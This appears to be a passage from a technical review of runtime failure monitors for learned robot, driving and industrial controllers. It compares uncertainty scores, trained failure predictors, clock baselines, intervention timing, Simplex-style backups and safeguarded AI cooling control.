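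Combining the scores also helped more on some tasks than on others. FIPER was no more accurate than its entropy score alone on the block-stacking and T-shape-pushing tasks. The largest gain was on the chair-pushing task, where FIPER was 96% accurate, compared with 80% for either score alone.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) extends such tests to generalist policies that can handle some unfamiliar scenes but not others. It compares a new uncertainty score, VFD, with FIPER's two scores, logpZO and STAC. It reports high accuracy for VFD on real-world tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit or a pan, in the background. The alarm thresholds for these tasks come from only ten successful runs each, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%.

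Confident mistakes are harder to catch because the scene can look familiar and the sampled plans can agree. In the taxiing study, the network that steered by a marking at the side of the runway may have made this kind of mistake. An ensemble trained on the same images could make the same mistake, with its members agreeing on the wrong answer. Requiring both scores to be high before raising an alarm makes this worse, because the monitor then misses any failure that either score misses.

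STAC caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, such as by stalling or drifting off course. Agia and colleagues therefore combined it with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, in a monitor called Sentinel. The model receives a description of the task, the time limit and a video of the run so far, and assesses whether the robot is making progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either part detects a failure. It caught 93% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of STAC alone. When the model received only a single image instead of video in the box-closing task, it flagged every run.

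In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The sample is small, so even a monitor that catches three-quarters of failures would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

The vision-language model also took an average of 14 seconds to respond. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because a robot that has stalled or put an object in the wrong place does not usually need immediate intervention. A car travelling at 130 km/h would cover half a kilometre in that time.

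## Tests of predictors trained on a controller's own failures

A monitor that looks for novelty or erratic plans can miss a confident mistake in a familiar scene. If the controller has made that mistake in earlier runs, engineers can mark where it went wrong and train a second network to recognise the situations that led to the error. This predictor may take camera images, measurements such as speed and position, or the controller's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another). Roboticists call this introspection, although the predictor is often a separate program with no access to the controller's workings. In the taxiing study, engineers could have used recorded runs near the misleading runway marking to train a predictor to raise an alarm there, even if the controller's outputs looked normal.

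### Labels, horizons and the shortage of failures

Engineers often know only whether a run succeeded, not when it began to go wrong, so they have to decide which steps to label as dangerous. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a predictor for robot arms, labels every step of a failed run. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, label only the 20 control steps before the failure. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use a label that rises steadily over a failed run of T steps:

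label at step t = t / (T − 1)

Suppose a robot drops a cup at step 60, and the run counts as failed when time runs out at step 100. Labelling every step as a failure trains the predictor to treat step 5 as dangerous, although nothing has gone wrong yet. If only the last 20 steps are labelled as failures, the labels start 20 steps after the drop. A label that rises steadily through the run is 0.05 at step 5 and 0.6 at the drop, which is more sensible but still a guess.

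Liu and colleagues trained SAFE separately with whole-run labels and rising labels on a set of simulated tasks. With whole-run labels, its balanced accuracy was 80%, but its alarms came on average 93% of the way through failed runs, counting a missed failure as 100%. With rising labels, the average alarm came earlier, at 64%, but balanced accuracy fell to 69%. For the researchers' own image-based detector, rising labels both made alarms earlier and raised balanced accuracy.

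The prediction horizon is how far ahead the predictor looks. A longer horizon could give people more time, but the signs of failure may not exist yet. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, changing the horizon from 1 to 30 control steps barely affected accuracy or the timing of alarms.

Serious failures are also scarce. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), learning to predict a robot's navigation failures directly from images is impractical because catastrophic failures are too rare to supply the training data. The paper instead uses one model to predict errors in the robot's depth estimates and another to estimate how likely those errors are to cause a failure. Research on robot arms mostly avoids the shortage by studying controllers that fail often. OpenVLA, a policy used in several of the tests below, succeeds in only 54% of runs on a standard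 set of ten simulated tasks.

### Early predictors for drones and cars

Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, built a predictor for a small drone flying through dense forest. The drone's software estimated distances from a single camera and chose among 78 possible paths, each five metres long. To label the images, the researchers added a stereo camera and treated its readings as correct. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly judged to be clear or blocked. This gave them 60,000 labelled images without any labelling by hand.

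When the predicted risk passed 0.5, the drone moved without turning for three seconds at a time, until the images became reliable again. With the predictor, it flew more than 1,000 metres on average before the pilot had to prevent a crash, which is about 11 minutes at its speed of 1.5 metres per second. The predictor flagged overexposed images, rapid turns and open ground, and identified bad distance estimates better than the vision system's own uncertainty did. However, the vision system fed a conventional planner, and its errors are easier to label than those of a network that controls the drone directly. The researchers also designed the emergency manoeuvres around failures they already knew about.

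Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a predictor on the failures of a network that determined a car's speed and steering from camera images. They divided about 150,000 recorded driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They used the first to train the driving network, the second to train the failure predictor, and the third to test both. The predictor needed separate data because the driving network made unrealistically few errors on the recordings it had trained on.

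The network counted as failing if its steering or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a threshold at any time in the next two seconds. The thresholds ranged from 5 degrees of steering-wheel angle and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The researchers then compared two hypothetical cars, one that handed over the scenes with the highest predicted risk and one that handed over at regular intervals.

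With a quarter of the driving time handed over, the reported safety gain was 154% under the loosest definition and 19% under the strictest. If the gain compares the number of failures left by the predictor with the number left by regular handovers, the predictor removed about 70% of failures under the loosest definition and 37% under the strictest, while regular handovers removed 25%. The predictor also did better than uncertainty estimated with dropout.

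These figures assume a perfect handover. Failure meant disagreeing with the human driver, so handing over control removed it by definition. The network never drove the car, so its errors could not accumulate. Many of its failures occurred at junctions, partly because it had no route to follow. Turning left where the driver turned right counted as a failure but is not necessarily dangerous. Even a correct two-second warning would be far shorter than the ten seconds that Regulation 157 normally allows before an automatic stop.

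From 2020 on, Kuhn and colleagues trained failure predictors on recorded disengagements of test vehicles. A disengagement is a more realistic label than a disagreement with a recording, because the automation was driving and its own actions had led to the situation. But a failure that nobody notices enters the data as normal driving, and a cautious test driver may take over when the car would have driven on safely, so the predictors partly learn when test drivers become uneasy.

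### Whether predicting failure is easier than driving

Hecker and colleagues conclude that predicting failure is easier than predicting the right driving decision. There is a good argument for this when the right decision is ambiguous. Suppose drivers at a junction turn 90 degrees left half the time and 90 degrees right the other half. A network trained to minimise squared error, as theirs was, will output the average, which is straight ahead, and be wrong by 90 degrees every time. Nobody can predict from the image whether the error will be to the left or the right, but a predictor can easily learn that it will be large.

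The argument is weaker for mistakes that come from too little data. A predictor needs examples of such a mistake, and engineers who have those examples could use them to train the controller instead. The study did not test this alternative. Researchers could test it directly by training the driving network on two-thirds of the recordings and checking whether that removed more failures than keeping one-third for the predictor.

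The results also depend heavily on the definition of failure. Under the strictest thresholds, handing over the riskiest 10% of driving time improved safety by only 7% over regular handovers. Hecker and colleagues suggest that small irregularities in human driving masked the signal. Their claim therefore seems right for large errors in recognisably difficult places, but they have not shown that it holds in general.

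### Using a robot policy's internal activations

Engineers now want one failure predictor to cover many tasks, because vision-language-action policies accept written instructions and may receive one that nobody has tested. *SAFE* trains a small network on the policy's last-layer activations, using successful and failed runs from several tasks. In its simpler version, the network turns each step's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total of these numbers. Calculating the score takes less than a millisecond per step.

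As with STAC, the total can rise merely because failed runs last longer. In the LIBERO simulator, a run ends only when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so counting steps alone would separate failures from successes perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing all of a task's runs at the length of the shortest one.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the simpler version of SAFE reached 81% on new runs of familiar tasks and 78% on tasks it had not been trained on. The best alternative reached 74% on the unseen tasks.

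On a real robot arm, *SAFE* used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. No method scored above 64% on unseen tasks, which *SAFE* attributes to the failures on the real robot being more varied. In one simulated setting, the policy mostly failed the same way whatever the task, with unstable movements that took the arm out of the camera's view. The activations during these failures were similar across tasks, so a predictor that had learned the pattern on seven tasks could recognise it on three others. The real-robot result suggests that good performance on unseen tasks depends on the failures resembling those in the training data.

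To broaden what the predictor has seen, *SAFECAST* reruns the policy with distracting objects added to scenes and instructions reworded. It uses the new runs to train the predictor and set its thresholds. It measures the predictor's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect predictor.

| Real-robot policy | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
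|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0, raising an alarm on every run would have scored higher than either method. This is partly because the F1 score does not count successful runs in which the predictor correctly raised no alarm, and more than half of the test runs failed. The scores are also averages over nine threshold settings, some of which suit a particular use better than others. Adding more kinds of altered scenes and instructions generally made the predictor worse, so engineers cannot just include every possible change. *SAFECAST* acknowledges that the predictor may still fail in conditions outside the chosen alterations.

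### Predicting the result of the next actions

A scene can look normal just before a robot makes a bad movement. ReAP therefore uses two networks. The first estimates risk from the current camera images. The second predicts how the first network's internal representation of the scene will change after the robot carries out its planned actions, and estimates the risk of the result. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk passes its threshold. When Liu and colleagues retrained the second network without the planned actions, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 60%.

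ReAP was compared with other monitors on four policies in simulation. FIPER learns only from successful runs, so comparing ReAP with it is a useful check on how much the recorded failures add. In the detection times, a missed failure counts as 100% of the run.

| Policy | ReAP: balanced accuracy, detection time | FIPER: balanced accuracy, detection time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77%, 33% | 81%, 81% |
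| π0 | 87%, 40% | 87%, 52% |
| π0.5 | 79%, 31% | 82%, 49% |
| Fast-WAM | 78%, 59% | 60%, 59% |

Learning from failures brought earlier alarms but no gain in accuracy on three of the policies, and raised accuracy considerably on the fourth. With OpenVLA, ReAP caught an average of 61 of 75 failures, and its alarms came an average of 8% of the run's length before the failure began. The failure start times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated them from still images. On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs of each task.

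Unseen tasks were again much harder. When Liu and colleagues held three of OpenVLA's ten tasks out of training, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 68% on those three. A novelty score trained only on successful runs reached 66%, and this 2-point gap is smaller than the variation of about 7 percentage points in ReAP's result between repetitions. The researchers also set the thresholds using successful runs of the unseen tasks, which engineers would not have for a truly new instruction.

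### From simulated veins to physical ones

Engineers can generate as many failures as they want in simulation, but a predictor trained on them must also work on the real machine. Robertshaw and colleagues tested this approach with a robot that pushes and turns a guidewire and catheter through veins in the head, which doctors use as a route to place electrodes near the brain. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulated model of one person's veins, with random changes to their shape. The researchers trained one failure predictor for each of two stretches of the route, using recorded runs from the same model. They tested the system on this model and on a second person's veins, with 250 simulated runs in each condition.

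| Stretch and veins | Controller's success rate | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, training veins | 85.6% | 36 of 36 | 2.3% | 23 steps |
| Second, training veins | 98.4% | 4 of 4 | 0.8% | 22 steps |
| First, new veins | 42.0% | 144 of 145 | 6.7% | 27 steps |
| Second, new veins | 91.6% | 21 of 21 | 0.9% | 22 steps |

The lead times correspond to about 2.9 to 3.6 seconds. The third row seems at first to strongly support the idea that failure is easier to predict than to avoid, because the controller failed in most runs and the predictor missed only one failure.

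Elapsed time alone might explain much of this result, however. The simulator allowed each test run 450 steps, or about a minute, while successful runs took only 10 to 13 seconds on average. If most failures were runs that reached the limit, an alarm at step 430 of any unfinished run would give 20 steps' warning of them and rarely interrupt a successful run. The predictor could have learned this rule because its inputs included how far the run had progressed. The study did not compare the predictor with an alarm based only on elapsed time.

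The researchers then ran the robot 20 times under X-ray guidance in 3D-printed copies of the veins, and it succeeded 14 times. Predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. On the first stretch, the average risk in successful runs was above the 50% warning threshold for much of the later part. On the second stretch, it reached about 40% to 60%. An operator would therefore have received many warnings during successful runs.

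Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the wire's motion, its timing or the coordinates extracted from the images differed from those in the simulation. Timing is a plausible cause, because successful physical runs averaged 85 to 188 seconds, depending on the condition. Friction also differed, and all four physical failures in the second person's veins involved substantial friction between the device and the rigid plastic. Six failures in total are too few to estimate how many the predictor would catch.

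The researchers recommend recalibrating the predictor with physical runs, and *SAFECAST* gives some evidence that this can work. A predictor trained in simulation, with thresholds set on altered real-world runs, achieved an F1 score of 0.52 on a real robot arm. One trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs scored 0.48.

### When the controller changes

A predictor of this kind learns from the past failures of one version of a controller. Engineers use the same failures to improve the controller, and a successful update can make the predictor less useful. Suppose a controller fails 100 times in 100,000 runs. The predictor was trained on examples of the kinds of failure that account for 90 of these, and it catches 95% of them, but it catches only 20% of the other ten. Overall it catches 87.5%. An update then eliminates 80 of the familiar failures and none of the unfamiliar ones.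 The controller now fails only 20 times in the same number of runs, but the predictor catches just 57.5% of those failures. It may also keep raising alarms in situations that the new controller can handle.

Retraining a controller can also change what its internal activations represent, which is a problem for predictors that use them. *SAFE* found that two versions of one policy, trained for different robots, had such different activations that each version needed its own predictor.

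ReAP uses only camera images and planned actions, so engineers can apply it to another policy without redesigning it. When Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's runs and tested it on π0, its balanced accuracy was 82%, compared with 87% when they trained it on π0's own runs. When they trained it on π0's runs and tested it on OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 77% when they trained it on OpenVLA's own runs. Replacing the whole policy is a bigger change than most updates, so an ordinary update might reduce accuracy less. But both policies attempted the same ten tasks, and an update that also adds new tasks could reduce it more.

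Retraining the predictor is quick, since a SAFE network typically takes less than a minute to train on one graphics processor. Collecting failures of the new controller takes more work, as it does when recalibrating a threshold. None of the robot-arm or guidewire studies updated a controller and then measured how much the old predictor had deteriorated, or how many new failures it needed to recover its performance.

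## Whether alarms come early enough and whether acting on them helps

Elapsed time alone may explain much of the guidewire predictor's success. It can inflate a monitor's score in any test where successful runs stop early and failed runs continue to a time limit.

### What a clock can score

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how much of a monitor's accuracy a clock could match. They replaced the monitor's score at each step with the number of steps elapsed, and kept the same calibration runs, threshold rules and measures of accuracy. The clock uses no data from cameras, joint sensors or the controller.

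Suppose the clock raises an alarm at step τ on every run that is still going. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful runs that have ended by then, and F_F(τ) the share of failed runs. The alarm catches 1 − F_F(τ) of the failures and leaves F_S(τ) of the successes alone, so

balanced accuracy = ½ [1 − F_F(τ) + F_S(τ)]

The best τ is the step where F_S exceeds F_F by the most. If that gap is D⁺, an alarm based only on elapsed time can score at most ½(1 + D⁺).

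Suppose ten runs succeed and ten fail, with a limit of 60 steps, and the gap is largest at step 40, when eight successes and one failure have ended. D⁺ is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the ceiling is 85%. An alarm that sounds at step 40 in every run still going reaches this ceiling, because it catches 90% of the failures and does not sound in 80% of the successes. If every run lasted 60 steps, D⁺ would be zero and the ceiling would be 50%, the same as guessing.

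Engineers can calculate this ceiling from run lengths before building a monitor. Li and colleagues did so for 25 sets of runs released with FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, and the ceiling was at least 76% in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful runs also continued to the limit. A high ceiling makes a good score weak evidence that a monitor recognises anything other than elapsed time, but it does not prove that the monitor relies on elapsed time.

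The researchers also tested the effect of the stopping rule alone, using 816 new simulated runs of a robot policy called GR00T N1.7. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50.0% when every run of a task continued for the same number of steps, and it rose to 96.5% when they cut the same runs off at the moment of success. The rise was nearly certain in advance because every failure lasted until the step limit, but it shows how much the stopping rule can raise accuracy without making failures any easier to recognise.

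### FIPER against the clock

Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's settings by time-weighted accuracy, which, unlike balanced accuracy, gives less credit for later alarms:

time-weighted accuracy = ½ [average of (1 − alarm time) over failed runs + share of successful runs without an alarm]

Alarm time is a fraction of the task's maximum length, and a missed failure contributes zero. A monitor that caught every failure halfway through, with no false alarms, would score 75%, while one that never raised an alarm would score 50%.

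Li and colleagues reran FIPER, which looks for unfamiliar observations and scattered plans, on its original five tasks.

| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: clock | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy: clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66.1% | 72.6% | 54.2% | 51.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 73.2% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing a T-shape | 71.2% | 97.1% | 55.4% | 52.5% |
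| Folding a rope | 85.0% | 85.0% | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Pushing a chair | 96.9% | 100.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% |

The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four tasks. On time-weighted accuracy, it never significantly beat FIPER and was clearly worse on the block-stacking and rope-folding tasks. This counts in FIPER's favour, but the clock's thresholds were set on the calibration runs and were not the best possible. An alarm time chosen with knowledge of the test runs would have beaten FIPER's time-weighted accuracy on stacking (64.6% to 61.7%) and on the T-shape (57.0% to 55.4%).

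On the T-shape task, FIPER and the clock both caught nearly every failure, but FIPER also flagged 56% of the successful runs, compared with 6% for the clock. FIPER's problem was not late alarms, since with thresholds set at the 95% level, it raised about four-fifths of its correct alarms before the clock's alarm time. The clock does better because its alarm comes after most of the successful runs have ended.

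Comparing only runs that are still going at the same time removes this advantage, because the clock then makes the same prediction for all of them and scores 50%. A quarter of the way through the maximum length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 54.7% for sorting, 60.1% for stacking and 53.3% for the T-shape, where it was not reliably better than chance. Some runs that eventually failed may still have been going well at that point. The audit did not establish when each failure began, so it could not measure FIPER's lead time.

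A timer would also have done almost as well as Sentinel on the chair-pushing robot. An alarm at step 24 on every unfinished run would have caught the same ten failures, with two false alarms instead of Sentinel's one.

Elapsed time is still useful. If a job that normally takes ten seconds has been running for thirty, an operator should look at it. Li and colleagues used 1,248 further runs of fixed length to test whether camera images would improve a predictor that already used the robot's movements and actions. Adding image information raised the predictor's ROC-AUC by only 0.35 percentage points, well short of their target of 2 points. The policy had chosen those actions using the images, so the actions may already have contained most of the useful information in the images.

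### The last moment at which help works

An alarm halfway through a run may be early enough for a stalled gripper but too late for a sliding load. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the last time step at which an emergency stop still prevents failure. Their robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at full speed, and the run fails if the object falls off. They replayed each failed run repeatedly, moving the stop later if it had saved the object and earlier if it had not, until they found that time step. They did this in simulation and, with more effort, on a physical robot.

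They then counted an alarm on a failing run as correct only if it came before this deadline. A later alarm counted as a false positive, even though the run did fail. Their predictor, also called PREFAIL, learned from labelled failures and compares the object's movement with the tray's. On the physical robot, 94% of its alarms were correct by this standard, and it caught 98.5% of failures. Ten versions of Xu and colleagues' FAIL-Detect flagged every run. However, FAIL-Detect learns only from successes, so the comparison does not show how much tracking the object's movement helps.

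Shangguan and colleagues also report a timeliness ratio:

timeliness = time of the alarm / time of the last useful stop

The best ratio is 1, because stopping a factory robot earlier than necessary wastes time. PREFAIL scored 0.93 on the physical robot. If the last useful stop came 0.8 seconds into a run, an alarm at 93% of that time would come 56 milliseconds before the deadline. That can be enough for an automatic response, but a person would need a much earlier alarm to have any time to react. In the researchers' example, the robot slowed down automatically as the predicted risk rose. It would otherwise have dropped its load after 0.86 seconds, but it finished the run safely in 1.3 seconds. Moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

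The deadline for an alarm depends on what the responder can do. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every few steps, then restarted from each saved state many times. In some restarts the policy continued, while in others the robot first paused, released any object it seemed to be holding, and pulled back. They counted a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least half.

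Of 66 failures by a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 had a saved state that was recoverable by letting the policy continue. When the scripted recovery was also available, that number rose to 34. Neither response worked from any saved state in the other 32, so no alarm could have prevented those failures without a better response. Among the 14 failures, the last recoverable state typically came at step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped the object, the last recoverable state was typically 34 steps before the drop, so a person watching for a visible mistake would have acted too late.

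When the only response was to let the policy continue, each monitor also raised its alarm too late, after the last recoverable state, in more than half of the failures where both times were known. But an alarm at a random moment would have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, so much of the lateness came from how early the chance to recover ended. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports that a policy's internal features can predict failure before an estimated point of no return, but leaves interventions to future work.

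### The price of a false alarm

Even when a run can't be rescued, stopping it early and starting again can save time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether this was worthwhile, counting a reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. One of their monitors, which raised an alarm when the robot's hand had stopped making progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit. Each failure it caught saved the equivalent of about 0.09 resets, but each false alarm wasted about 1.24, almost 14 times as much.

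With 14% of runs failing, acting on the monitor's alarms would have been worthwhile only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1.0% of successful runs. It raised them on 7.25%, so never intervening would have been better. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would be only about 3%. The researchers examined 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on standard measures of detection and timing, but the researchers could not establish for any of the 15 combinations that acting on the alarms was better than ignoring them.

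This result depends on how bad a failure is and how often the policy fails. Every failure in the study was a run that reached its time limit, so stopping early saved only time. If failure meant a broken robot or an injured person, a much higher false-alarm rate could be worth accepting. In three of the six tests where the researchers had weakened the policy to make it fail more often, acting on one monitor's alarms was estimated to be better than never intervening.

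### Asking a person for help

An early system, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), handed control to a person instead of resetting the robot. It extended the DAgger procedure so that the robot asks for help in novel states, where the members of an ensemble disagree, and in risky states, where a second network estimates a low chance of finishing the task. A familiar task, such as threading a narrow gap, may still be risky.

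The supervisor specifies how often the robot may ask. If the limit is 1% of steps, the system sets each threshold so that about 1% of the states it has visited exceed it. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to their own and the estimated risk has fallen below a stricter threshold, which prevents control from switching back and forth. Hoque and colleagues describe the burden on the person as

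burden = number of handovers × (switching delay + actions per handover)

With human help available, a robot using ThriftyDAgger succeeded in every test of a simulated peg-insertion task and a physical cable-routing task. In another study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%. These results show that a person can rescue a robot that asks for help at a suitable moment. But pegs and cables generally stay put while someone takes over, so these tasks are a much easier test of whether the request comes early enough than driving would be.

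### Calling a stronger policy

Chen (2026), in *AEGIS*, replaced the person with a second, more capable policy. A small network computes a risk score from the weaker policy's internal activations, and when the score passes a threshold, the stronger policy takes over for at least 30 steps. Chen ran 700 simulated task attempts with each arrangement, from the same starting conditions. The weaker policy alone failed in 646 of them.

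| Arrangement | Failures rescued |
|---|---|
| Switching when the risk score is high | 10.1% |
| Switching equally often, ignoring the score | 4.6% |
| Switching at random | 5.1% |
| Going back and retrying with the weaker policy | 15.5% |
| Using the stronger policy throughout | 31.9% |

The two controls used the stronger policy about as much as AEGIS did, so the extra rescues came from the timing of the switches. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the simulator did not always give the same outcome twice. When Chen resampled from repeated runs, AEGIS's typical lead over switching that ignored the score fell from 5.4 to 2.5 percentage points. Retrying with the weaker policy also rescued more runs than AEGIS did.

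AEGIS also spoiled 10 of the 54 runs in which the weaker policy had succeeded alone. Whether that matters depends on how often the controller succeeds without help. Let b be that success rate, s the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and l the share of successes that it spoils. The intervention helps overall only if

(1 − b)s > bl

AEGIS turned 10.1% of failures into successes (s) and 18.5% of successes into failures (l). At those rates, it would lower the success rate of any controller that already succeeded more than about 35% of the time. The weaker policy succeeded in only 7.7% of runs, which left many failures to rescue. A better controller would probably have different rates, but it would also have more successes to lose.

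### An AI supervisor that takes over

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests RoboHarness-Zero, a supervisor in which a vision-language model watches a robot policy through the robot's cameras. The model, GPT-6 Astra, normally checks progress every eight seconds of simulated motion. If the robot has stalled or chosen the wrong object, the model first rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, it can move the robot itself by writing short programs, then return control to the policy.

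On 200 simulated household scenes, the supervisor raised the success rate of a policy called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone and lost 11 of the 115 in which the policy had succeeded. By the inequality above, a supervisor with the same rates would benefit a controller with a success rate of up to about 82%. A control condition that only repeated the original instruction every eight seconds succeeded in 56.5% of scenes, so the overall gain depended on the model's judgement. But the control condition also succeeded in 17 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, so some of the supervisor's rescues were probably chance. Shen and colleagues identified 23 rescues in which the policy stalled on a step and the robot completed that step after the model intervened.

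Most of the remaining failures were failures to recover. In 48 scenes, the robot failed both with and without the supervisor, which had raised a stall alert in 35 of them and intervened in 46. Across all 200 scenes, the robot succeeded in 19 of the 31 where the model only reworded the instruction and in 20 of the 65 where the model took over. Takeovers generally followed harder failures, so the two rates do not show that rewording is the better response. In three scenes, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. After five other takeovers, the policy could not find or select its target from where the model had left the robot.

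The supervisor was also slow. Waiting for the model took up 87% of each run's real duration, a delay that is acceptable in simulation but not in a moving vehicle. With four other policies, it rescued only 18 of 141 failed runs, although it made just one of their 59 successful runs fail.

### The links that remain untested

These studies test different parts of the sequence from alarm to rescue.

| Study | Compared alarms with a deadline | Response | Result of the response | Setting |
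|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shangguan and colleagues | Yes | Automatic slowing | Safe finish in the reported example | Physical robot |
| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Yes | Reset or scripted recovery | No saving established | Simulation |
| Hoque and colleagues | No | Human control | Success in every run | Simulation and physical robot |
| Chen | No | Stronger policy | 10.1% of failures rescued | Simulation |
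| Shen and colleagues | No | New instruction or AI takeover | 43.5% of failures rescued | Simulation |

Only one of the three studies involved people, and it was the one that did not measure a deadline. To study both together, researchers would have to replay failures and find the last moment at which a person's correction still works, allowing for the delays in computing, delivering and understanding the alarm. They would then have to compare the outcomes with those of people who received no alarm, and count the runs that would have succeeded if people had not stepped in.

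## Trials in plants and power grids

In a working plant or aircraft, engineers can calculate how long a backup controller would still be able to recover, and switch to it before that time runs out. They cannot find this limit by replaying a failure to see when a rescue would last have worked. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out this arrangement, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performance controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the machine. A simpler controller stands by, and a small program determines when to switch. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

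The switching program does not judge whether the complex controller is acting sensibly. It checks only whether the backup could still cope. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the machine safe, which is everything outside the backward reachable set for that controller. The program switches if the machine could leave R before the backup takes effect. For a car with a backup that simply brakes, this means switching when the distance to an obstacle falls to

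v × d + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, d the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. At 30 m/s, with braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 75 metres to stop. A one-second delay adds 30 metres, so the program has to switch at 105 metres. If the backup is a person who takes ten seconds to respond, the delay adds 300 metres instead, and the warning has to come at 375 metres. At that distance many obstacles will still turn out to be harmless, so a human backup means more unnecessary handovers as well as earlier ones.

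Simplex is attractive here because it does not require a list of the learned controller's limits. It does require a backup that can recover from every state in R, and a trustworthy measurement of the current state. That measurement is hard to get when a camera is the main sensor. TaxiNet, the kind of network that Chakraborty and Bansal studied, estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from a wing camera. If the network mistakes a side marking for the centreline, a switching program that relies on the same estimate will not detect that the aircraft is out of position.

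Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, used several kinds of monitor to check a neural network for aircraft taxiing. Their architecture follows an aviation standard for keeping complex functions within safe bounds. The demonstration system kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. This shows that the arrangement can work, but not how often the monitors would miss a failure in service.

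### Cooling plants

Conditions in cooling plants change slowly, and most plants already have a rule-based controller that can serve as the backup. From 2016, a learned system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres and operators applied them, but the operators found that this took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient permissible action.

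The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the action it chose from the rest against the operators' list of safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system then checked it against a list of its own. If the plant still broke a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, without sudden changes. Operators could also turn off AI control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary rules.

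Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, even though Google had confined the system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system failed over or operators overrode it, so the trial is better evidence of the savings than of the safeguards. When the network's confidence estimate for an action was low, the system chose another action, without necessarily alerting the operator.

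Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give a much fuller account of a similar system. They adapted Google's algorithm to two sites with the building-controls company Trane. One was a university cooling plant, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Ten networks predicted the energy use and the future sensor readings for each candidate action. The controller kept an action only if

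μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction for a sensor, σ the spread among the ten networks, and u the upper limit for that sensor. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with a predicted temperature of 44.5°F passes if the spread is 0.3°F, but fails if the spread is 0.8°F. Disagreement among the networks thus acts as a safety margin that widens where they have little data. In 5% of decisions the controller did the reverse with the actions that had passed, and favoured uncertain ones in order to learn from them.

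The plant ran on the building's ordinary rules until a Trane operator flipped a switch to allow AI control. It returned to those rules automatically if the controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. The researchers or Trane could also end AI control manually if they were uncomfortable with the controller's recommendations, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to resume it.

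Some of these returns to rule-based control had little to do with the limits of the networks. The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings, and building managers had never needed to state such constraints precisely. Some contradicted one another, which at times left no permissible action, so the researchers and Trane had to find and relax the conflicting constraints. The researchers also discovered some data faults only because the plant had disengaged the controller.

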